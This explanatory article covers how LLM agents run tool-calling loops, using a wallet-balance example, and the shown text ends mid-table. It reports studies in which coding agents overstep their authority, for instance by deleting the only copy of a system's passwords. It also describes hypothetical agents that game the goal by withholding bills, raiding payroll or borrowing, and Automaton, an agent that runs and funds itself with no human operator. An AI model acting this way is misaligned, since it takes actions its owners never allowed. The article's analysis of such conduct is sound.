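# Tool-calling loops in goal-directed LLM agents: how they work and how reliable they are

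## How a tool-calling loop works

A tool-calling loop connects a large language model (LLM) to other software so that the model can do more than write text. An LLM is a neural network that continues a given text one small unit (a token) at a time. By itself, it cannot look up a balance or send a payment. An ordinary program called the runtime sends the model text and inspects the output. If the output is a request in an agreed form, the runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model and the runtime together make up an agent. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

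A tool is a function, such as a balance query, that the runtime runs when the model requests it. For each tool, the runtime gives the model a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and permitted arguments. A tool call is the model's structured request, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The context is all the text the model receives as input for its next step: the instructions, schemas, goal, and the calls and results so far.

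When a model writes a call to a payment tool, no money moves. The model cannot run code, as Anthropic reminds developers in its platform documentation, so every call is a round trip: the model produces a request, the runtime executes it and reports back, and only then does the model continue. In outline the loop looks like this:

```
context = [instructions, tool_schemas, goal]
for cycle in 1 .. max_cycles:
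    output = model(context)
    append output to context
    if output is not a tool call: return output
    if output.tool == "finish": return output.arguments
    result = execute(output.tool, output.arguments)
    append result to context
return "stopped: cycle limit reached"
```

The model runs only on the third line. Everything else is conventional code, and one pass through the loop is a cycle. The model keeps no memory between cycles, so its fifth call can depend on a balance from the first only if the runtime kept that balance in the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. Each request to the model repeats the whole conversation, with the newest call and result at the end. The total text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of cycles, although the server can reuse its earlier computation on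 the unchanged beginning, which keeps the total computation closer to linear. Each request must also fit within the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one call. Codex stays under this limit by compaction, replacing older context with a summary.

The loop can end in several ways. Codex ends a run when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, and that message may be a question for the user or a report of success. Other agents have an explicit finish tool. The cycle limit stops runs that don't otherwise end, and Anthropic describes such limits as common. None of these mechanisms checks whether the work is done, so a run can end with a confident message even when the task is unfinished.

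Real runtimes add steps to this basic loop. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) places a validation step between the model's proposed action and its execution, and recommends heavier checks for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

### A wallet that must hold 100

Suppose an agent manages an operating wallet holding USDC, a digital token backed by dollars. It is told to keep the balance at or above a floor of 100 USDC, but the wallet now holds 82. The agent may transfer tokens from a reserve wallet holding 500, with a fee of 1 USDC per transfer deducted from the reserve. It has four tools: `get_balance` reads the balance of a named wallet, `transfer` moves tokens, `get_transfer_status` looks up a transfer by its identifier, and `finish` ends the run. Only `transfer` is a state-changing call, meaning one that changes something outside the agent.

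A run in which nothing goes wrong takes six cycles:

| Cycle | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_balance(operating)` | 82 |
| 2 | `transfer(reserve, operating, 50)` | accepted, identifier T1 |
| 3 | `get_transfer_status(T1)` | completed |
| 4 | `get_balance(operating)` | 132 |
| 5 | `get_balance(reserve)` | 449 |
| 6 | `finish("Operating wallet holds 132 USDC")` | run ends |

After the transfer of 50, the operating wallet holds 82 + 50 = 132 and the reserve holds 500 − 50 − 1 = 449. A transfer of 18 would also have reached the floor, and the instruction doesn't determine which amount is right.

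Half of the run is checking. The reply on cycle 2 shows only that the payment system accepted the request, so the agent checks the transfer's status on cycle 3 and then reads both wallets. The operating wallet's balance of 132 shows what arrived, and the reserve balance shows what was taken out, including the fee. If the transfer had gone through twice, the operating wallet would hold 182 and the reserve 398.

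A few lines of code could handle the clean run above without a language model, by testing whether the balance is under 100 and sending 50 if so. Anthropic calls a system that follows a predefined path a workflow and one in which the model directs the process an agent. It advises developers to use the simplest arrangement that works, which here is the script. The model starts to be worth using when something happens that the script doesn't cover, such as a transfer hanging or the owner adding a condition in plain English that no programmer foresaw. The example is this small so that readers can check every number by hand.

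### What starts a run

Nothing is running after cycle 6. If a payment of 40 leaves the operating wallet that night, the balance drops to 92, below the floor, and the agent does not respond because no program has called the model. "Keep at least 100" is a maintenance goal, a condition that must stay true over time, but each run of the loop ends, so something outside the model has to start the next one.

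In Codex, a person usually starts each new turn. Bolin describes how the closing message hands control back to the user, whose next message opens another turn. This suits a request to edit a file, but with a standing goal, the user has to monitor the goal and remember to prompt the agent.

A timer removes the dependence on memory. Sigil Wallet's *Agent Loop*, the documentation of an agent that trades on a test network of the Solana blockchain, describes a runtime that wakes every 60 seconds by default and passes the current balances and recent transactions to the model. The model then either proposes an action or does nothing until the next waking. Each waking starts from the latest data on the blockchain, so an old balance cannot remain in the context and mislead the model. However, the agent also has no record of what it intended a minute ago. If a top-up were still on its way and absent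 from the recent transactions, a fresh reading of 82 would look like a reason to send another.

An agent that checks a balance every 60 seconds can take up to a minute to notice that it has fallen below the floor, and its readings will miss any dip that reverses between them. Shorter intervals cost more money. A model call every minute already comes to 1,440 a day, nearly all of them made when nothing has changed. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026), an article for the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless, reports that users of OpenClaw complained of large overnight bills from their always-on agents. OpenClaw is an agent program that made these timed wake-ups, known as heartbeats, a default feature.

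Alternatively, an event can start the run. A small program watches the wallet and starts a run only when the balance falls below 100. The model then costs nothing while the balance is high enough, but keeping it there depends on the program's notice arriving. A designer can combine the two options by having ordinary code check the balance on a timer and call the model only when the balance is too low.

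### Where the design came from

The alternation of reasoning and action goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted Google's PaLM-540B model with a few worked examples that alternated written "thoughts" with actions and their results. The paper defines the context at step t as the history of observations and actions so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the agent as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives each possible next action a probability based on that history. A thought is then an action that changes only the context. For question answering, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer, within a limit of five or seven steps depending on the test.

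On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of wrong answers by hand and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, and these often involved the model getting stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

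Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts themselves contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game, to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task at hand. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of prompting, but a weaker one to the loop as a structure, since a model still needs some way to get a real balance into its context.

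Other researchers trained the model to call tools. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model of 6.7 billion parameters insert candidate tool calls into ordinary text, and then executed them. They kept a call only if including it with its result made the following words easier to predict, by a set margin, than including no call or the call without its result. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls in place. In use, the software paused generation at each call, inserted the result and let the model continue. All five tools were read-only (question answering, Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator). Toolformer did not yet call tools in a loop, because Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input to keep the model from calling tools endlessly.

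Commercial interfaces followed within months. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a developer's function was needed and to return its arguments in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The developer's program ran the function and passed the result back to the model. Willison, in *OpenAI*, a blog note published the same day, called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". OpenAI already advised developers to have users confirm any action with real-world consequences, such as a purchase, and warned that text returned by an untrusted tool could lead the model to take unintended actions.

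Each new tool still needed its own connecting code. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a common standard (MCP). Whoever runs a service puts a server in front of it, and any agent with an MCP client can connect. In the pseudocode above, MCP changes where the schemas come from and where `execute` sends the call, but not the loop itself. It also spreads responsibility for enforcing limits more widely. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and must enforce their own limits. The protocol reached its fifth release in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of MCP's development kits.

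### Automaton, an agent that watches its own balance

Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source agent first released in February 2026, closely resembles the wallet example. It pays for its own computing. It has a cryptocurrency wallet that can hold USDC and a separate balance of prepaid credits, which it spends on model calls and the machines it runs on. The credits correspond to the operating wallet and the USDC to the reserve.

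Automaton runs two processes. The inner one is a ReAct-style loop whose context includes the credit balance on every turn, so the model doesn't need to call a tool to check it. The outer one is a heartbeat, a background program that runs scheduled tasks, including credit monitoring, even while the inner loop sleeps. According to Conway Research's *Releases*, the project's version notes, the heartbeat wakes the agent when credits are low and USDC is available. The model can then call a top-up tool that buys between $5 and $2,500 of credits. The runtime also makes a small purchase at startup without involving the model. Since version 0.2.1, it also buys credits and retries once when a request for a new machine fails for lack of them.

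The credit balance also determines how the agent runs. In the `normal` tier it uses a leading model and a fast heartbeat. In `low_compute` it switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops inessential tasks. In `critical` it keeps model calls to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue. At zero the tier is `dead` and the automaton stops. If the slower heartbeat in `low_compute` also applies to credit monitoring, the agent checks its balance less often, and with a weaker model, just as credits run low.

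The version notes also record a bug relevant to any agent of this type. Automaton can create and fund copies of itself, but until version 0.2.0 a balance function in the funding code returned the parent's balance instead of the child's. Even if the model reasoned correctly, it would have based any top-up decision that used this number on the wrong wallet.

Christopher, who is not part of the project, describes the same balance-watching design and noted in February 2026 that nobody had yet verified whether Conway's computing service worked at any meaningful scale. He also reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. The design includes configurable spending limits, and the person who launches an automaton can audit every change it makes to itself. But Conway Research built it to run without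 a human operator, so the heartbeat can start a run and the model can pay for the next one before anyone has reviewed the first.

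## What the goal says and what it leaves open

The agent in the wallet example is told to "keep at least 100 in the wallet". Checking whether it succeeded requires turning this instruction into a condition on the balance over time, and at least three conditions fit. For example, the balance b(t) at time t might be 120, 96 and 132 in three hourly readings.

| Goal | Condition | Result on 120, 96, 132 |
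|---|---|---|
| Reach the floor once | b(t) ≥ 100 at some time t | true |
| Never fall below the floor | b(t) ≥ 100 at every time t | false |
| Restore the floor within an hour | whenever b(t) < 100, b(t′) ≥ 100 for some t′ between t and t + 1 hour | true |

The reach-once goal is met at the first reading, so an agent pursuing it could have called `finish` before the balance dropped. The never-below goal fails at the reading of 96, and no later deposit can change that. The restore goal is still met because the wallet holds 132 an hour after the low reading.

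That last result depends on looking only at the readings. The balance could have dropped below the floor a minute after the 120 reading and recovered a minute before the 132 reading, spending almost two hours under the floor with the same three readings on record. An agent that checks hourly can't confirm that a one-hour deadline was met unless it also reads the wallet's transaction history.

Researchers had a vocabulary for these differences well before LLM agents. An agent stops pursuing an achievement goal once it has reached the desired state, whereas it keeps pursuing a maintenance goal. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, write both in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a sequence of states. "Eventually φ" is true if φ holds in some state from now on, "always φ" if it holds in every such state, and "φ until τ" if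 φ holds in every state before one in which τ does. Reaching the floor once is "eventually b ≥ 100", and never falling below it is "always b ≥ 100". The restore goal is "always, if b < 100 then eventually b ≥ 100" with a deadline added. Their notation can't express the deadline because it orders states without timing them.

In the running example, the wallet holds only 82 when the agent starts, so "always b ≥ 100" is already false. The owner presumably wants the agent to raise the balance to at least 100 and then keep it there. Dastani and colleagues describe a goal of this shape for a calendar assistant, which must schedule a meeting and then, because diaries change, keep the participants available until it takes place. For the wallet, the same pattern gives "eventually, b ≥ 100 until the owner cancels". When the condition is false at the start, their method first adopts an achievement goal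 to make it true and then begins maintenance.

### Acting before or after the breach

An agent can maintain a condition reactively, by repairing it after it fails, or proactively, by acting when it expects a failure. Later work credits this distinction to *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006). *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Duff, Thangarajah and Harland, 2014) includes a repair goal and a preventive goal in the definition of a maintenance goal. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) builds on both papers and writes a maintenance goal as maintain(k, m, S, F). Once the context k holds, the agent keeps the condition m true until it believes either S or F. S is called the success condition, but it only marks when the goal stops mattering, for example because the owner has closed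 the wallet. F marks when the agent gives up.

While the goal is in force, the agent monitors m. If it believes that m is false, it adopts an achievement goal to restore it. If m is still true but a look-ahead procedure predicts that it will become false, the agent adopts an achievement goal to prevent that. It returns to monitoring once the problem is resolved.

For the wallet, m is b ≥ 100. A reactive agent acts when it believes that b < 100. The never-below goal forbids b < 100, so the agent can satisfy it only if it never has to act. Suppose the balance is 132 and a bill of 40 falls due tonight. The reactive agent pays the bill, finds 92 in the wallet and sends 50, bringing the balance to 142. A proactive agent computes 132 − 40 = 92 beforehand, sends the 50 first and then pays, so the balance goes from 132 to 182 to 142. Both agents end with the same balance and pay the same fee, but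 only the proactive agent keeps the balance from falling below 100.

However, Harland and colleagues expect look-ahead to be imperfect and to reach only so far into the future. The agent can know about scheduled bills, but perhaps not about someone else's charge. If as much as 30 can leave the wallet between the start of a top-up and its arrival, the agent has to start the top-up when the balance is at 130. How much it sends is a separate decision. If other people can withdraw any amount at any time, no top-up rule can guarantee the floor, and the owner has to settle for the restore goal or restrict withdrawals.

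*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a similar idea from control theory called homeostasis, in which a system corrects itself as a variable approaches the edge of its safe region. The paper adds a slower outer loop that revises the region when breaches keep happening. If the wallet dips under 100 every Friday, perhaps the floor or the payment schedule is wrong. But an agent that lowers its own floor to 80 has changed its instructions, which the owner may not have allowed. In the paper, the outer loop can also escalate to a human, which seems the safer choice for a wallet.

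### What "keep at least 100 in the wallet" leaves open

The owner's sentence supplies only one of the four parts of Harland and colleagues' definition, the condition to keep true (m). It leaves out when to start, when to end and when to give up. The condition is also less definite than it looks.

The full instruction in the running example specifies USDC, but an owner may leave that out, making it unclear which tokens count. If the wallet holds 82 USDC and 20 of another dollar-backed token, it is either 18 short of the target of 100 or 2 over. Pending transfers raise a similar problem. Once the payment system has accepted a transfer of 50 but not completed it, the balance is 82 without the transfer and 132 with it. An agent that ignores the pending transfer may send a second 50, while one that counts it may leave the wallet at 82 long after the transfer has failed.

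The sentence also specifies where money should go but not where it should come from. In the running example, the owner permits transfers from the reserve. Without that permission, an agent whose credentials also give it access to a payroll wallet would have to infer whether it may use that money. The reserve can also run out. If it holds 12, the agent can send 11 after the fee, which brings the operating wallet to 93 and leaves nothing for an emergency, or it can leave the 12 alone and report the shortage. In Harland and colleagues' account, the agent retries a failed repair goal unless the designer has made its failure part of F. Without that provision, an agent with an empty reserve would keep attempting a transfer that cannot succeed.

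These gaps differ in kind. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish semantic ambiguity, where a request has several readings that each lead to a complete answer, from underspecification, where it lacks information the agent needs. The question of which tokens count is an ambiguity, while a missing source of funds is closer to underspecification. Authority is a separate issue, because an agent can understand what the owner wants and still not know what it is allowed to do to get it.

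An agent can satisfy the goal's wording in ways no owner would accept. One agent keeps a balance of 120 by refusing to pay a bill of 40. This is the same strategy as in Harland and colleagues' example of proactive maintenance, where a robot saves its battery by doing less. Another agent empties the payroll wallet into the operating wallet. A third borrows 50, so the operating wallet shows 132, although 50 of that is owed to a lender. `get_balance(operating)` returns a number above 100 in all three cases, so a check on that number alone passes them.

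Some of this behaviour is easier to detect than the rest. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the instruction does not authorise, even implicitly, and that either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. Taking money from the payroll and borrowing both fit this definition. Refusing to pay a bill does not, because a withheld payment changes nothing in the wallet. A monitor built on this definition would miss the refusal, so the owner needs to give the agent a separate goal of paying approved bills on time.

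Whether an action does harm is a poor test of whether the agent had the authority to take it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their authorisation, counts some actions as going beyond the assignment even though they do no direct damage. One example is an unrequested reaction to a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. By the same standard, an agent that borrows 50 for an hour without permission has overstepped, even if it repays it at no cost.

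Broad permissions also fail to separate the actions a goal requires from those that go beyond it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 11 of which the day's goals required and 7 of which went beyond them. Spending, sending and deleting each included actions of both kinds, so a user who grants "may spend" also approves some of the overreach. The wallet agent's `transfer` tool has the same problem, because a permitted transfer from the reserve and an unauthorized one from the payroll differ in a single argument.

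### How often agents ask, assume or overstep

Most of the controlled evidence comes from coding agents, whose commands change files and servers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a test release, with 32 versions of each instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how uniquely they identified the target (four levels) and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems (two levels). The environment and the correct action stayed the same across versions, so changes in behaviour could be attributed to the wording.

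The agents ran in isolated containers and acted without human confirmation. A fixed program compared the state before and after each run. It recorded a safe success if the agent did only what was intended, and an overstep if the agent acted on the wrong object or more broadly than necessary. An LLM labeled the runs that ended without action. A human checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85.

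| Agent program and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

These are shares of all runs, and most of the remainder stopped with a plan or a dry run. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5%. When an agent acted, it overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked, so it had more safe successes and more oversteps than any other model, and it would have ranked first on a benchmark that scored only completed tasks.

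Safe successes fell most when the target was unclear. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%, and the agent touched the wrong object in 75.1% of these runs. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

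Agents also asked more often when the target was unclear, but asking did not rise steadily when the action was unclear. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent missing a target can ask a specific question, such as which of several branches is meant, while a vague intention leaves it with nothing specific to ask about. If the same holds for tasks involving money, the wallet agent should be fairly good at asking which wallet is meant and worse at noticing that nobody has told it what to do when the reserve is empty.

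The agent program also made a difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues conjecture that an explicit tool for asking explains the gap. The results call for some caution because two of the three models are small, each task credits only one correct action, and a human reviewer in a real deployment would have stopped some of the mistakes. The finding about possible damage is more reliable than the exact rates because it appeared in all five combinations.

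Qu and colleagues studied overreach when the task is clear. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, some project files and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agent products they tried deleted the passwords. Their main benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether spelling out the agent's authority helps. For 76 scenarios they prepared two prompts, identical except that one included a block stating what the user consented to. Without the block, the share of runs in which Claude Code overreached rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The increase for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they also varied four other features of the scenarios, and they treat the larger figure as an upper bound.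 One of the paired results also moved from 21.1% to 6.6% when they regenerated the scenarios with a different random seed.

The choice of agent program had a more dependable effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a program that asks before it continues. OpenHands also had a higher task completion rate, 74.8% against 69.9% for Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The automatic scoring probably overstates overreach somewhat. In a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

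### How much asking helps

In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the run ended when the agent asked a question, so the results can't show how much an answer would have helped. Pu and colleagues tested this by taking tasks that agents could do, deleting one or two pieces of necessary information, and running the agents again with and without a tool called `ask_user`. Another LLM, which knew the original instruction, responded through the tool but answered only questions about the missing pieces. The full set has 285 altered tasks from three benchmarks.

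The clearest results come from 100 tasks drawn from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use across many MCP servers. Each score below is the share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full instruction | Information removed | Removed, may ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
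| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking for clarification recovered between 21 and 32 percentage points, but no model got back to its original score of 100%. Those original scores partly reflect how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, since they kept only those that these three models could pass. They also chose half of the altered tasks because agents had failed them in every trial run, so the gain from asking is more useful than the fall to between 39% and 47%, which should not be taken as the typical effect of a vague instruction.

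The gain was much smaller elsewhere. On a set of simulated office tasks, it was between 4.2 and 7.1 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software faults, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on that benchmark, but its score for partial progress was 7 points higher in the runs where it had the tool for asking. A difference of that size can evidently arise by chance, so the office results are hard to trust.

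Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues noticed that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about phrases such as "the file", but sometimes detected that information was missing when the phrase was deleted. "The wallet" is similarly vague when the owner has more than one.

An LLM judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs in which the model asked questions. Across models, the most common flaw in the questions was bundling several requests into one.

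### When a question is worth its cost

Pu and colleagues state the usual rule that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the loss from asking. In the simplest case, the answer would settle the matter, and the agent should ask when p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L. Here p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the loss from asking.

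Suppose that interrupting the owner costs $2 worth of attention. The agent must send either $18 or $50 and has an even chance of choosing the amount the owner would prefer. A wrong choice costs one extra $1 transfer fee, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. This is less than $2, so the agent should guess. Now suppose the reserve is empty and the agent is 95% sure that the owner would let it use the payroll wallet. If it is wrong, salary payments bounce, which costs $400. The expected loss from guessing is 0.05 × $400 = $20, so the agent should ask. It would have to be more than 99.5% sure before guessing made sense.

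The agent also has to ask before it acts, since the owner can't easily reverse a completed transfer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) criticises earlier methods for setting a confidence threshold and treating an answer as equally useful at any stage of a run.

Agents partly follow the rule in weighing how much a question would burden the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, and in others that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs, the agent asked the attentive user 266 questions and the executive 124. The executive's answers still raised the score for partial progress by 16.7 points. The original prompt, which didn't describe the user, led to 62 more questions than the executive prompt and added another 6.6 points. The attentive-user prompt led to 80 more questions than the original but added only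 2.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the questions the agent asked even when it was told the user was busy.

Agents respond poorly to the size of the loss. The rule implies that an agent should ask more questions when L is larger. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 42.0% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 47.1% when it could spread, and the pooled rate of action hardly changed. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it points to a weakness in relying on an agent to apply the rule by itself, since the calculation is only as good as the agent's estimates of p and L.

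The rule also should not decide what the agent is authorized to do. If the loss in the payroll example were 30 instead of 400, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. That is less than the cost of a question, so under the rule the agent would take the money without asking. Few employers would accept this reasoning from a bookkeeper. Expected loss can help the agent choose which of several permitted actions the owner would prefer, but it cannot make an action permitted. For that, the agent needs the owner's approval or a limit that it does not recalculate each time.

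A more practical objection is that nobody may be awake to answer a question from an unattended loop. If each hour under the floor adds a loss of 5 and the owner wakes in eight hours, the loss from asking is 2 + 8 × 5 = 42, which is more than the expected loss of 20 from using the payroll. The rule then favours guessing while nobody is watching. Frequent questions are also a problem, because people who receive many requests may stop reading them. An agent that wakes every minute and asks a question 1% of the time sends about 14 a day, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts.

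The agent can partly solve this by asking early, just as a proactive agent tops up early. If the reserve drops to 12 at 4 p.m., the agent can already foresee the problem. Asking then costs 2, compared with 42 for the same question at night.

The runtime can also store the answer and put it in the context of every later run. A question about the top-up amount is not worth asking for one transfer, but if the answer applies to the next 30 transfers, the expected saving is 30 × 0.5 = 15. By this reckoning, an agent with a standing goal should ask more questions than one with a single task, at least near the start. But according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that agents must keep asking questions in proportion to how long they run, or risk catastrophe.

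The easiest remedy is for the owner to answer the foreseeable questions in advance. A fuller instruction might read: "Until I cancel, keep at least 100 completed USDC in the operating wallet, and restore it within an hour if it falls below. Use only the reserve. Do not borrow. Pay approved bills on the day they are due. If the reserve cannot cover a top-up, make no transfer and message me." This settles each of the open points above and rules out all three unacceptable agents. Qu and colleagues' results give some reason to think stating the limits would reduce overreach, though perhaps by less than their paired test suggests.

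Even this version doesn't cover every case. Suppose the wallet holds 120, the reserve is empty and an approved bill of 40 falls due today. Paying it leaves 80, which is below the floor, and the agent can't restore the floor within the hour. Delaying payment keeps the balance above the floor but makes the bill late. The owner hasn't said which instruction takes priority, so the agent must either ask or choose which one to break.

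## How the agent chooses its next tool call

On every cycle, the wallet agent must pick one of several possible calls. In the ReAct policy, this choice depends on the history. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes it depend on the goal as well, but assumes for simplicity that the agent observes its whole environment and always acts the same way in the same situation. Neither assumption is generally true of an LLM agent. It sees only what its tools have reported, and its policy is a probability distribution π(a | h, g) over actions a, given the history h and the goal g.

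The probability distribution over possible next tool calls comes from the model's ordinary text prediction. A call such as `transfer(reserve, operating, 50)` is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. The software running the model draws one token at a time. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

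Suppose the model gives a 90% chance to reading the balance, 8% to a transfer and 2% to finishing, and the three calls differ in a single token. At temperature T = 1, the agent transfers money without first reading the balance in 8% of runs. At T = 0.5, it does so in about 0.8%. At T = 0, it always picks the most likely token, which removes the randomness but doesn't help if the most likely call is wrong.

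### What shapes the probabilities

Training gives a model its initial tool preferences, including some that nobody intended. *BiasBusters* (2025) reports that extra exposure to one of several interchangeable tools during training made a model choose that tool more often, although it never came close to a dominant share of the choices.

Tool descriptions affect the choice more directly. Under MCP, the model chooses using only the request and each tool's name, description and input schema (*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, 2026). In the *BiasBusters* experiments, the best predictor of the choice was how closely the description matched the request in meaning. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that adding a usage example, assertive wording or a claim of active maintenance to a description could substantially shift the choice between tools that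 all seemed suitable, even though none of these edits changes what a tool does. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of the descriptions of 856 MCP tools.

The easiest way to see how earlier results affect the next call is to edit the history and sample that call again. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 150 moments when the model had pointlessly repeated a call and 80 when a repeat was reasonable because the same call had returned something different before. The table shows how often the model made the call in question.

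| History given to the model | Pointless repeat | Reasonable repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Same, with a note that the agent had proposed the call | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Just after the call first ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

A record of running a call had a large effect on whether the model repeated it, while having only proposed the call had almost none. The effect of the record weakened as the history grew. With the full history, the model could partly tell a pointless repeat from a useful one, but it still made the pointless call about one time in six.

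### Three histories of the wallet example

If the agent has not yet read the wallet's balance, it should call `get_balance(operating)` next. Transferring 50 without checking the balance wastes a fee if the wallet already holds 120, and is too little if it holds 30.

In the second history, the agent read the operating wallet six hours ago and got 132. Its next call should be to read the wallet again, because a bill of 40 could have reduced the balance to 92 since then. A low reading would also need checking, because someone else might have topped up the wallet. The model can tell how old a reading is only if the context includes the time of each result and the current time.

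In the third case, the agent has just read a balance of 82 and sent 50, and the payment system has accepted the transfer as T1 but not completed it. The agent should call `get_transfer_status(T1)`. Another balance reading could return 82 whether T1 is slow or has failed, so it wouldn't show whether the agent should send more. If the transfer is still pending, the agent has nothing useful to do yet and no tool for waiting. It should end the run with a message that T1 is pending, and the runtime should start another run a few minutes later.

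A read is the right tool call in all three cases because it takes one cycle, whereas the agent may be unable to undo a transfer.

### One call, a plan or a program

In the loop described so far, the agent chooses one call at a time, so each result can change the next choice. Some models can also request several calls at once. Choosing calls one at a time requires a model call for every step, and each step is another chance for the agent to stray from its goal or repeat an earlier step.

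An agent can instead plan first. With 82 in the wallet, it might plan to send it 18, check the transfer's status and finish. If a bill of 40 clears before the transfer, the wallet ends up with 82 − 40 + 18 = 60, but an agent that follows the plan exactly still reports success. Planning first typically fails this way, because the agent doesn't update the plan when the facts change. Replanning after each surprise fixes this, but makes the agent more like one that chooses step by step. The plan also has to stay in the context. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Mehta and Datta, which found that removing plans from the context sharply hurts performance.

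A third option is for the model to write a short program that makes several calls. The runtime executes the program without returning to the model after each call. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared this "code mode" with ordinary MCP calls on ten tasks, using a Qwen model.

| Tools available | Method | Tasks passed | Tokens per task | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Ordinary calls | 90% | 87,460 | 9.8 s |
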